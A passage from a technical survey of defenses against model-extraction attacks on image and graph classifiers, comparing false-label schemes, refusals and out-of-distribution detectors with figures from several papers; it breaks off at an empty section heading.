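On CIFAR-100, the defense cuts the clone's accuracy from 50.9% to 9.7% when the thief trains on soft labels. But the thief can discard the probabilities and train on the top class alone, which raises the clone's accuracy to 22.0%. Returning only hard labels, with no other defense, would have limited the clone to 27.4%. The defense evidently damages the probabilities more than the top class. The thief also does better with hard labels on MNIST.

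The two loss terms work better together than alone. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, isolation alone lowered clone accuracy by 4.3 points and induction alone by 1.2 points, but together they lowered it by 10. It's a little surprising that induction, the term aimed at OOD queries, did so little by itself. *Isolation and Induction* says this is because induction teaches the clone less but doesn't actively mislead it.

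Benign accuracy fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. Against JBDA with soft labels, the defense reduced the clone's accuracy on MNIST from 73.0% to 57.9%, but changed the accuracy of the other three clones by about 2 points or less. The other defenses in the speed test took between 1.98 and 25.4 times as long to answer queries. This defense adds work during training instead, because the owner has to train a clone alongside the product.

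A defender can also combine these methods. When the researchers added adaptive misinformation to the network they had trained, the accuracy of the hard-label clone of the CIFAR-100 classifier fell from 22.0% to 12.5%.

### A separate detector and random answers

*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) is a defense against data-free attacks, whose generators start from noise and produce many strange pictures. It uses a vision transformer, a type of image network, as a separate detector. The transformer is already trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large public image collection, and the defender trains it further on the target's own data, without needing any outliers.

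The transformer turns each picture into 1,024 numbers, z. For every class c, the defender computes the average μ_c of these numbers over the training images and their covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how widely they vary and how they vary together. The score of a new picture is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This measures distance relative to the spread of the class. If each picture were described by one number instead of 1,024, a picture 6 units from the average would score 9 in a class with a standard deviation of 2, and 36 in a class with a standard deviation of 1. The formula requires inverting a 1,024-by-1,024 covariance matrix for each class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few for that matrix to have an inverse, so a defender would have to pool the classes or otherwise adjust the matrix.

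When the score passes the threshold, the service sends a random answer with probability p and the true answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose p = 0.7, so an honest customer whose picture scores past the threshold still has a 30% chance of getting the target's real answer. Adaptive misinformation would almost never send that customer the real answer.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Clone, no defense | Clone, MisGUIDE | Clone, adaptive misinformation |
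|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 22.5% | 14.0% |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 24.3% | 13.4% |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| Benign accuracy | 95.5% | 91.8% | 77.2% |

DFME may collapse partly because each of its slope estimates needs true answers to two nearly identical pictures. If the service flags both pictures and draws its random numbers independently, both answers are true only 9% of the time. But DisGUIDE instead trains its generator on disagreement between clones, and its clone's accuracy fell almost as far, so the random labels must also harm the clone directly.

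The defense lowers accuracy for honest users by a substantial 3.7 points. If the flagged honest pictures were as easy to classify as the others, the detector flagged about 6% of them. Adaptive misinformation protected the model even better in this test, but only because Gurve and colleagues ran it at a setting that lowered accuracy for honest users by 18 points. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, adaptive misinformation had little effect on these two attacks. Such comparisons mean little unless researchers first set the defenses to give honest users the same accuracy.

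In a separate test with Knockoff Nets queries, MisGUIDE held clones to between 13.6% and 17.5%, with a benign accuracy of 93.78%.

MisGUIDE has to run a transformer on every query in addition to the target model. The transformer was also a better classifier than the targets it protected, scoring 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.5% and 77.5% for the targets. A company that had such a transformer might therefore prefer to sell it instead of the target.

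### Graded poison and backdoors

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Inference Poisoning*, assume a stronger thief, who has plenty of ID data and can send as many queries as he likes. Their detector uses an energy score, which comes from the classifier's raw scores z_k, before the softmax. The usual definition is:

energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so raw scores of (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) give identical probabilities, with well over 99% on the first class. A detector based on the maximum softmax probability would pass both. The two inputs have energies of about −10 and −3. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so an energy detector might flag the second input.

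The defense then strongly poisons its answers to OOD queries with high energy and weakly poisons its answers to those with lower energy. The weaker poisoning limits the damage when the detector narrowly misclassifies an honest query as OOD.

Misleading labels for out-of-distribution queries don't affect a thief who sends in-distribution (ID) data. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second step, which uses a separate reliability score to pick out difficult ID queries and gives them labels that plant a backdoor, a hidden response to particular inputs, in the clone. The owner can later test a suspected copy for the backdoor and use the result as evidence of theft. Honest customers who send difficult pictures may get these labels too. Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method protects better than two earlier defenses, including against thieves with enough ID data, but they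 give no figures there.

### Disturbing a network that classifies graphs

The defenses above all protect image classifiers. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) presents GraphRP, a defense for graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Model reprogramming changes what a trained network does by adding learned signals to its inputs or inner layers, while its original parameters stay fixed. Researchers normally use it to adapt a network to a new task, but GraphRP uses it to spoil the answers to suspicious queries.

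The detector looks only at the structure of the graph. It computes simple statistics, such as how many edges each node has and how often a node's neighbors are joined to each other, along with several eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the connections. The defender sorts the training graphs into five clusters by these features. For each query, the detector measures the squared distance d to the center of the nearest cluster and turns it into a weight:

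α = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − τ)))

Each layer of the network then adds a disturbance to its node features H:

H′ = H + α · λ · tanh(δ)

The defender learns the vector δ during training, and λ limits its effect. On outlier graphs, the training loss falls as the KL divergence between the disturbed and original answers grows, until the divergence reaches a set threshold. On in-distribution graphs, the loss is lower when the answers are correct.

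The weight changes more gradually than in adaptive misinformation. A graph at a distance 0.1 below the threshold receives 27% of the disturbance, and one 0.1 above it receives 73%. Honest users whose graphs are near the threshold therefore get slightly altered answers instead of completely false ones.

Wen and colleagues attacked the service with Knockoff Nets queries and three clone architectures. A thief can try several architectures and keep the best clone, so the table shows the most accurate of the three:

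| Target's task | Benign accuracy, without and with GraphRP | Best clone, soft labels | Best clone, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 94.5% → 93.2% | 93.4% → 78.2% | 88.4% → 75.3% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 66.3% → 64.7% | 68.5% → 57.5% | 65.6% → 54.5% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 84.5% → 81.6% | 82.0% → 68.2% | 78.2% → 65.5% |

The best clones lost between 11 and 15 points, more than under any of the five other defenses compared. With adaptive misinformation, the best soft-label clones reached 88.2%, 63.3% and 79.8%. Wen and colleagues write that GraphRP reduces accuracy for honest users by less than 2%, but their results for NCI1 show a loss of 3 points. Small differences on MUTAG are weak evidence because it contains only 188 molecules.

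GraphRP added 7.9% to the time needed to answer queries, while adaptive misinformation more than doubled that time and prediction poisoning made the service eight times slower. The owner doesn't have to retrain the original network, but does need outlier graphs to train the disturbance.

The paper's experiments are much better evidence for the defense than its theorem, which gives a lower bound on how much worse the clone must be than the target. The bound is roughly the size of the disturbance's effect on the answers to OOD queries, minus 2M · TV, where M is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the ID data and the thief's queries (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap). The first term can't be much larger than M, so the bound guarantees nothing unless TV is below about one half, which excludes queries very different from the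 training data. When the queries are very similar to the training data, the detector will barely react, and the first term shrinks toward zero.

GraphRP still depends on attack queries being OOD, an assumption that its paper states and that *MISLEADER* had called unreliable a year earlier. On MUTAG, Wen and colleagues tested a thief who mixed 10% of the private training data into his queries. This raised one clone's accuracy from 60.3% to 63.6% under GraphRP, and from 76.5% to 81.7% without a defense. Most of the thief's queries were still OOD, so the test provides little evidence about a thief whose queries all resemble the training data.

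### The designs side by side

The table compares these defenses with adaptive misinformation. Inference cost means the extra computation for answering queries.

| Defense | Detector | Answer to an OOD query | Extra training data | Inference cost | Tested with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive misinformation | Maximum softmax probability | Wrong answer from a second network | Outliers | About double | Yes |
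| Ensemble of diverse models | None | Answer from one of five networks that disagree | Outliers, and labeled data for the secret hash task | About 2.5% for single queries, up to five times for batches | Yes |
| Isolation and Induction | None | Answer from which a clone learns little | Outliers | None | Yes |
| MisGUIDE | Mahalanobis distance in a vision transformer | Random answer 70% of the time, otherwise the true one | None beyond the transformer's pre-training | One transformer pass per query | Yes |
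| Categorical inference poisoning | Energy score | Strongly or weakly poisoned answer | – | – | – |
| GraphRP | Distance from the structure of the training graphs | Answer from a disturbed network | Outlier graphs | 7.9% | Yes |

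## How do false labels damage a stolen copy?

A false answer harms a thief in two ways. He doesn't get the true answer he paid for (the one the target would have given without a defense), and he trains his clone on an error. Two defenses that flag the same queries withhold the same true answers, so they differ only in how much harm the errors add.

The table lists four kinds of false answer. The example in the last row comes from *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, in which Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine what attackers gain by stealing a model.

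| False answer | Where it occurs | What the clone can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | MisGUIDE | Very little, because the errors tend to cancel out |
| Reliably wrong label | Adaptive misinformation, on images like the training data | One class to which the image does not belong |
| Near-uniform probabilities | Classifiers trained with outlier exposure | To be unsure about such images |
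| Consistent output of a different function | The fake classifier of Shafran and colleagues | Boundaries that play no part in the real task |

The same defense can return several kinds of false labels. The misinformation model learned to mislabel images like the training data, so an honest customer whose photograph the detector flags usually gets a wrong label. The model learned nothing about cats, so for a thief's cat pictures it is just a fixed function that differs from the target model.

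### Random labels

Suppose a classifier has 10 classes, and the service answers a share q of similar queries with a class drawn at random. The true class then makes up 1 − q + q/10 of the labels, and every other class makes up q/10. The gap is 1 − q, so the true class stays the most frequent until q reaches 1. At q = 0.9, it accounts for 19% of the labels, and each of the others accounts for 9%. A clone that learns the most frequent label for similar queries therefore still learns the right one.

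In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner trained on mislabeled data can still reach the best possible accuracy if it has enough data, the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes, and the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. In their simulation on handwritten digits, a small network stayed close to its full accuracy until about 90% of the labels were wrong, and then its accuracy collapsed.

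Random labels do raise the number of queries a thief needs. Zhu and colleagues measure how much of the true signal survives in the labels for an input by its relative signal strength:

strength = min over classes j of (p̃_max − p̃_j) / (p_max − p_j)

Here p lists the class probabilities before the errors, p̃ lists them afterwards, and "max" marks the largest entry in each list. The clone's extra error is then at most about

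ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n)

where κ is a chosen level of signal strength, ε is the share of inputs that fall below it, V measures how complex the clone can be, and n is the number of labels. Random labels shrink every difference between classes by the factor 1 − q, so the strength is 1 − q everywhere. To keep the second term constant, n has to grow as 1/(1 − q)². By this calculation, which is not a measurement, the thief needs 4 times as many queries at q = 0.5, 11 times as many at q = 0.7, and 100 times as many at q = 0.9.

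An older experiment fits this rule well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled digits to correctly labeled ones. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23, where the rule predicts 21.5. With all the correctly labeled digits available, a network reached 91% even with 100 random labels for each correct one. Rolnick and colleagues explain that in a large batch of examples, the random labels push the network in directions that roughly cancel out, while the pushes from correct labels add up.

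Random labels may hurt a thief more than these results suggest, because a defender replaces correct labels with errors, while Rolnick and colleagues added errors and kept every correct label. If a thief sends 50,000 queries and the service answers 90% of them falsely, he gets only 5,000 true answers. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones, so the 45,000 missing true answers probably hurt this thief more than the 45,000 false ones.

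The errors also fall on unusual pictures, where they seem to do less harm. When Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labeled CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy dropped only about half as much as with mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs. Randomly labeled white noise did not lower it. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) added up to 300,000 unrelated images with random labels to CIFAR-10 and found that the harm faded as the number of images grew. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were also wrong, the unrelated images even improved accuracy. Wei and colleagues suggest that memorizing these images left the network less capacity to memorize the wrong CIFAR-10 labels. But in both studies the network also trained on many correctly labeled CIFAR-10 photographs, which a thief usually lacks.

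MisGUIDE did far more damage than this research suggests. It gives random labels to 70% of flagged queries, so even if it flagged every query, the true class would still get 37% of the labels on CIFAR-10, and each other class would get 7%. Yet the accuracy of DFME's clone fell from 88.4% to 22.5%. Under the rule above, 20 million answers at q = 0.7 are worth about 1.8 million clean ones, which may be too few for DFME. The theory also assumes that queries do not depend on earlier answers, but DFME's generator learns from those answers, so wrong labels also make its later queries worse.

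### Labels that are reliably wrong

A defender who never sends the true class can do more damage with the same number of false answers. The extra damage depends on which wrong classes the defender sends. For 10 classes, each cell in the table gives the frequency of the true class, followed by that of the most frequent wrong class.

| Share of false answers, q | Random class | Wrong class, spread evenly | Always the same wrong class |
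|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% / 5% | 50% / 6% | 50% / 50% |
| 0.7 | 37% / 7% | 30% / 8% | 30% / 70% |
| 0.9 | 19% / 9% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 90% |
| 1 | 10% / 10% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 100% |

If the service's false label for a husky is always "beagle", then "beagle" becomes the most common label for huskies once more than half the answers are false. The relative signal strength is then zero, and Zhu and colleagues prove that more data can't remove the resulting error unless the learner knows something else about the labels. Rolnick and colleagues saw the same limit in practice, where their networks tolerated errors that favored particular classes as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other.

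Even fewer false answers are needed to change the top label when the target is less confident in it. The target's true answer for the grey cat was 60% husky and 25% malamute. If the false answer for such cats is always malamute, malamute becomes the top label in the average answer at q = 0.26.

But a label that is always wrong also carries information. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) shows how to train a classifier using only "complementary labels", each of which names a class the example does *not* belong to. With two classes, a complementary label reveals the correct class. If a skin-cancer service reliably calls malignant moles benign and benign moles malignant, a thief who knows this can swap the labels.

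A wrong label carries much less information when there are more classes. If all 10 classes are equally likely beforehand, a correct label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a label that rules out one class carries log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. The correct label therefore carries about 22 times as much information as the wrong one, and the same calculation gives about 458 times as much with 100 classes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) states that with K classes, K − 1 different complementary labels for the same example are equivalent to one ordinary label, because together they rule out every class but one.

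Ishida and colleagues took 500 images of each handwritten digit and gave each image one randomly chosen wrong label. They trained a simple linear classifier on three quarters of the images and used the rest for tuning. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy with three digits, but only 56% to 59% with all ten. Part of that decline comes from the harder task, but their theory also predicts a loss. One term in their error bound is proportional to (K − 1)/√n for K classes and n labels, so going from 3 classes to 10 takes about 20 times as many labels to keep that term constant. *CAVA* (2026), a recent paper on such labels, describes current methods as workable only up to about 20 classes.

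A thief may be able to rule out more than one class from a single answer. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) presents training methods for examples with several wrong labels each, and a soft label can act like several wrong labels at once. The loss that trains the misinformation model penalizes only the probability of the correct class, so the model could satisfy it by giving about 11% to each of nine wrong classes and almost nothing to the right one. The class with the lowest probability would then be the correct answer, whereas a misinformation model that confidently picks one wrong class reveals less.

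These leaks contradict Kariyappa and Qureshi's claim that the false answers in adaptive misinformation are uncorrelated with the true ones and reveal "no information about the original predictions". Their evidence is the large Hellinger distance between the two, but a large distance shows only that the answers differ. In a two-class task, an answer that is always the opposite of the true one has the largest possible distance, yet it reveals the true answer. The claim may be roughly right for cat pictures, on which the misinformation model never trained, but it can't be right for images close to the training data.

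The thief can use this information only if he knows which answers are false. If the wrong labels favor certain classes, he also has to know the pattern. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) presents a training method for this case that requires the probability of each wrong label given the true class. For a classifier with many classes, a false label probably reveals too little to matter. For a yes-or-no classifier, a defender would do better to answer flagged queries at random.

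### Near-uniform probabilities

A classifier trained with outlier exposure gives nearly equal probabilities to every class when a picture looks unfamiliar. A clone trained on these probabilities learns to give similarly uncertain predictions for the picture. They do little active damage because they don't favor a wrong class, but they also give the thief little useful information.

Random labels have almost the same effect on a clone as labels that give every class equal probability. If the clone trains on many similar pictures with random labels, its average loss per picture is exactly the loss for a single picture labeled with equal probabilities. Wei and colleagues show that their random labels likewise make a network's predictions on unfamiliar images more cautious. However, individual random labels also pull the clone in many wrong directions during training.

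Near-uniform answers can still leak the true class. If the target gives husky 12% and every other breed 11% or less, a thief can discard the probabilities and train on "husky". Outlier exposure is meant to remove this small difference, but it does so reliably only for pictures like the defender's outliers.

### The output of a different function

False labels do more damage when similar pictures always get the same one, because the clone learns the errors as though they were part of the task. Contradictory labels for similar pictures partly cancel out.

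Shafran and colleagues illustrate the cost to the thief with a classifier of points (x, y) in a plane. The line y = αx separates the two classes. Honest inputs have an x between 20 and 80, but the thief can send any x from 0 to 100 and does not know where the honest range begins or ends. The defender leaves the line alone inside the honest range and draws other boundaries outside it:

| Boundary outside the honest range | Parameters to learn | Fewest points needed |
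|---|---|---|
| The same line | 1 | 2 |
| One new line on each side | 5 | 6 |
| Two new lines on each side | 9 | 10 |

The original line has one parameter, its slope α. Each new line adds two, a slope and an intercept. In the first row, the thief learns as much about the honest boundary from a point at x = 90 as from one at x = 50, because the same slope applies everywhere. In the other rows, he learns only about a false line from the point at x = 90. He has to learn all the lines because he can't tell which one matters.

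A thief who sees only hard labels needs more points than the table lists, because each label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. He would need about seven labels to find one parameter to within 1% of its range by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, or roughly 7, 35 and 63 labels for the three rows. The last row therefore needs nine times as many labels as the first, whereas the table lists five times as many points.

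In this example the thief would still do fairly well, since 60% of evenly spread queries would land in the honest range. But the honest range of an image classifier consists of realistic pictures, which are a tiny part of all possible images. A thief without relevant pictures may therefore use nearly all his queries on false boundaries.

To try the idea on real classifiers, Shafran and colleagues built a fake classifier that answers whenever the target's confidence is low. They prepared it in three steps:

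1. For each class, they took 5,000 training examples and fitted a statistical model to the target's raw scores for them.
2. They sorted the examples of each class into five clusters by visual features and recorded the center of each cluster.
3. They assigned a different class to each center, using five different reshufflings of the classes.

The fake classifier finds the center nearest to a query and draws raw scores from the model of the class assigned to that center. A picture that resembles one cluster of huskies might get scores typical of a beagle, while one that resembles another cluster gets scores typical of a poodle. This puts a false boundary between the two clusters. If the classes were not reshuffled among the centers, an unusual but genuine husky photograph would land near a husky center and get the right label, which would help the thief.

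The false boundaries can't be too intricate. Shafran and colleagues point out that neural networks trained with the standard method learn smooth boundaries first and tend not to learn more complex ones, so they made the fake task about as hard as the real one. Their clone agreed with the fake classifier more often than chance, so it learned some of the false boundaries.

Shafran and colleagues argue that this wastes both the thief's queries and the clone's capacity, because the clone uses some of its parameters for the fake task. The capacity argument is weaker, because they describe their own CIFAR-10 networks as "incredibly over-parameterized", and Wei and colleagues found that filling spare capacity with random labels did no harm. The damage probably comes mainly from the wasted queries.

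False labels can make stealing a model harder, but not impossible. In the first version of their paper, Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that an attacker with infinitely many examples could clone the entire system, including the defense. A clone of a dog classifier, for example, would repeat the original's errors on cats but work just as well on dogs.

### How much of the protection comes from false labels?

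Kariyappa and Qureshi tested what each part of adaptive misinformation contributes. On MNIST, they replaced the trained misinformation model with an untrained, randomly initialized network, and the trade-off between benign accuracy and clone accuracy got worse. That network also withholds the true answer, so the result suggests that training the model to be wrong adds some protection beyond withholding the answer.

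Another version had no detector and mixed a fixed share of misinformation into every answer. The service's accuracy dropped steeply while the clone's stayed high. This version also left out outlier exposure, so it doesn't show the effect of the detector alone.

In a FashionMNIST test without false labels, a clone of an ordinary classifier reached 65.87% accuracy, while a clone of a classifier trained with outlier exposure reached only 39.47%. Outlier exposure had already made the classifier's true answers less informative for unfamiliar pictures.

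That is a drop of 26 points before the defender returns any false labels. The full defense lowered the FashionMNIST clone's accuracy by 51 points in the 2023 re-test, from 71.6% to 20.8%. The two experiments used different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that outlier exposure could account for about half the protection on this task. A fair test of the false labels would compare them with the true answers of the same retrained classifier, not those of an ordinary one.

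### Lying or refusing

A service that suspects a query could instead refuse to answer it. The thief would lose the same true answers, and honest customers would know that something was wrong, so they could take a better photograph or ask an expert. Refusing is also closer to the usual purpose of OOD detection, which Kariyappa and Qureshi note is to flag unusual inputs for closer examination or human intervention.

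Results from Shafran and colleagues show how much this matters to honest users. At one setting, their CIFAR-10 service flagged 4.7% of honest queries, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.2%. The fake classifier's answers to honest queries were almost never right, so a service that refused those queries would have kept nearly all its correct answers. A simple calculation gives the difference:

| Result for 100 honest queries | No defense | False labels | Refusals |
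|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95.5 | 93.2 | about 93.2 |
| Wrong answers | 4.5 | 6.8 | about 2.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |

False labels raise the number of wrong answers by half. Refusals cut that number by more than half, because the detector flags many pictures that the target would have mislabeled.

The argument for returning false labels instead of refusing suspicious queries is that refusals give the attacker useful information. He can drop the refused pictures and train only on true answers, so the clone learns no false boundaries. He can also train his own detector, since every reply shows whether the service flags that query as suspicious, and the detector would help him pick queries that the service will answer. Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker who receives false labels needs such a detector, and that building one normally means collecting expensive in-distribution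 data.

How much refusals help an attacker depends on what pictures he has. If he has a large, varied collection, he can use the refusals to find the relevant part of it. If he has only pictures of house numbers and wants to copy an animal classifier, knowing that the service rejects house numbers won't help him much. He might also learn to recognize the false labels, which would then lose much of their advantage over refusals.

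Making false labels harder to detect also makes them more dangerous to honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest sharpening the misinformation model's probabilities or smoothing the target's until the two look alike, so that thieves can't recognize false answers by their confidence. An honest customer would then lose the only sign that an answer might be wrong. This may be acceptable for an app that names flowers but would be hard to justify for one that checks moles for cancer.

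As a compromise, a service can return the true answers of a classifier trained with outlier exposure. A customer who sends an unusual picture then sees low probabilities and has reason to doubt the answer, and the FashionMNIST result suggests that a thief learns much less than he would from an ordinary classifier. But the thief also sees the low probabilities, so he can discard those answers as easily as refusals. And if the service returns only hard labels, the customer sees a class name with no sign of how unsure the classifier was.

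## How well do detectors tell attack queries from honest ones?

A service has to decide which queries are suspicious before it can mislead a thief or refuse to answer. Most of the detectors described so far judge each query by itself. They do well when the thief's pictures look nothing like the training data and honest customers' pictures look just like it. They do much worse when either condition fails, and a real service can't assume that either will hold.

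### Scoring a single query

The simplest score is MSP, the probability the target assigns to its top class. ODIN adjusts it in two ways. First, it divides the target's raw scores by a large number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. Without this step, many pictures get a top probability so close to 100% that they are hard to rank. At a temperature of 1,000, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, but the small remaining differences show how far the top raw score is above the others.

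ODIN also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then scores the altered picture. The probability usually rises more for ID pictures than for OOD ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. This takes extra computation, because the service has to run the network twice and compute the direction of the change.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture lies from the nearest class. Most detectors compute it with a single covariance matrix for all classes and the target model's features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the raw scores. MisGUIDE computes it with a separate transformer. Categorical inference poisoning uses the energy score, which is computed from the raw scores.

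A detector can also be a separate classifier. The defender collects outside pictures and trains a network to tell them from the target model's training pictures. This requires guessing what a thief might send.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Each of these detectors gives a query a score, so the defender has to choose a threshold. The defender rarely has examples of attack queries but does have honest pictures, and often sets the threshold so that 95% of those pictures pass. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest queries that the detector flags, is then 5%. The miss rate is the share of attack queries that pass.

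A stricter threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more honest ones. When Atli and colleagues sent ImageNet photographs to a traffic-sign classifier, MSP caught 42% of them at a 1% false alarm rate and 77% at a 5% rate. For a classifier of 256 kinds of everyday object, MSP caught only 13% at a 5% false alarm rate, and catching 87% meant flagging 44% of honest queries.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD query gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

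The terms "true positive" and "false positive" can mislead readers who compare papers. Atli and colleagues count attack queries as positive, so their false positives are false alarms. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, say that they count honest queries as positive, which would make their false positives missed attacks. For MSP on CIFAR-10, Atli and colleagues report 33%, which is the share of attack queries that MSP caught. Mei, Zhang and colleagues report 34%, which by their definition is the share it missed.

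### A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs

Atli and colleagues built their own detector by replacing the last layer of ResNet-101, an image network already trained on ImageNet, with a linear classifier. They trained only this new layer, using the target's training pictures and 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Training it takes minutes on an ordinary processor once the other layers have processed the pictures. They tested the detector using 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as the thief's queries and each target's test pictures as honest ones.

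The last three columns of the table show how many attack queries the other detectors caught with 5% false alarms:

| Target's task | Trained classifier: caught / false alarms | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% / 1% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% / 1% | 77% | 94% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% / 4% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% / 7% | 39% | 43% | 12% |
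| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 63% / 44% | 13% | 11% | 5% |

The trained classifier did very well on four tasks but failed on the fifth, Caltech-256, where it let only 56% of honest queries pass. About 42% of the Caltech-256 classes are also ImageNet classes, so many of the thief's photographs were good examples of the target's task. Atli and colleagues had also left these overlapping classes out of the honest examples used to train the detector, which may have caused some of the false alarms. They conclude that their detector suits services with a narrow task better than general-purpose classifiers with thousands of classes.

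None of the other three detectors was reliable. The Mahalanobis distance matched the trained classifier on retina scans but caught only 12% of the photographs sent to the bird classifier. MSP caught 5% of the everyday photographs sent to the retina classifier, no better than flagging 5% of all queries at random.

Some of the high scores may reflect how the datasets were made. CIFAR-10 images and many traffic-sign images are tiny, and the researchers enlarged them to fit the network, which left them much blurrier than ImageNet photographs. A detector could separate the two groups partly by blur, and an attacker could defeat that by shrinking the attack images and enlarging them again.

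The detector did almost equally well when the thief's photographs came from OpenImages, another large public collection. This is encouraging, but OpenImages also consists mostly of everyday photographs, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle sketches, scans or generated images. Atli and colleagues accept that the detector would fail against a thief whose data closely resemble the training set.

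### What a trained detector learns

A detector trained on outside pictures may learn to recognize those pictures rather than unfamiliar pictures in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how often this happens. They trained detectors on half of an outside dataset and tested them on the other half. They then trained detectors on several outside datasets and tested them on one left out of training.

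One of their detectors was a linear classifier of the target's features, much like the one Atli and colleagues used. The table shows its AUROC beside that of a simple distance-based score that needs no outside data:

| Target's training data | Trained detector, familiar outside dataset | Trained detector, new outside dataset | Score without outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
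| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the trained detector did worse on new datasets than the score that used no outside data. A defender who tested it only on familiar outliers would have greatly overestimated its performance.

The reason is partly geometric. A linear detector looks for pictures that differ from the honest ones in a particular direction in feature space. Let Δ be the displacement of a new outside dataset from the honest data, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the outside datasets used in training. Lee and Kang show that the detector loses this much separation between honest and outside pictures, measured in standard deviations:

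loss = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

If the new dataset lies in the same direction as the old ones, cos θ is 1 and no separation is lost. At an angle of 60 degrees, half of it is lost. For ImageNet detectors whose inputs reveal which class a picture resembles, the average cosine was about 0.42, so they lost more than half of their separation.

More varied outside data reduces the loss. It shrank as Lee and Kang added outside datasets, and it was still shrinking when they added the last one. The 90,000 photographs that Atli and colleagues used covered 1,000 categories, so their detector may lose less than these figures suggest.

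Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show the same problem in a small image experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Defenses that train on outliers, such as adaptive misinformation and the ensemble of diverse models, run a similar risk.

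### Honest customers with different cameras

In most tests, the "honest" pictures come from the same collection as the training data. Mei and colleagues also took honest pictures from STL-10, a separate collection of animal and vehicle photographs, for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and from USPS, another set of handwritten digits, for the digit classifier. They tested MSP and the energy score as baselines for their own detector, which judges a customer's recent queries together.

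The miss rates below follow the paper's definition, with 95% of honest queries passing:

| Honest queries | Attack queries | Miss rate, MSP | Miss rate, energy | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 5.3% | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| USPS, sent to the MNIST classifier | FashionMNIST | 56.8% | 53.1% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 35.5% | 89.1% |
| STL-10, sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 58.1% | 77.4% |
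| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 63.5% | 84.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 90.6% | 91.8% | 59.9% |

MSP missed 5% of clothing pictures when the honest queries were MNIST digits, and 57% when they were digits from another source, although neither the classifier nor the attack had changed. The classifier was less confident on the new digits, so the threshold had to be looser to let 95% of them pass. An owner who kept the old threshold would miss no more attacks than before, but would flag more than 5% of the new honest queries.

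It is unclear what the percentages measure, but the flower results suggest that they are false-alarm rates, meaning the shares of honest pictures flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of attack queries. The flower classifier's accuracy, 88.82%, is 302 out of 340, so the honest test set probably had 340 pictures. The 51.18% and 63.53% on the flower task also match whole numbers of pictures, 174 and 216 out of 340. Under this reading, the 34% for CIFAR-10 would mean that MSP flagged about a third of honest queries. The AUROC is the same under both readings, and it also falls sharply when the honest pictures come from another source.

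### What the error rates mean in practice

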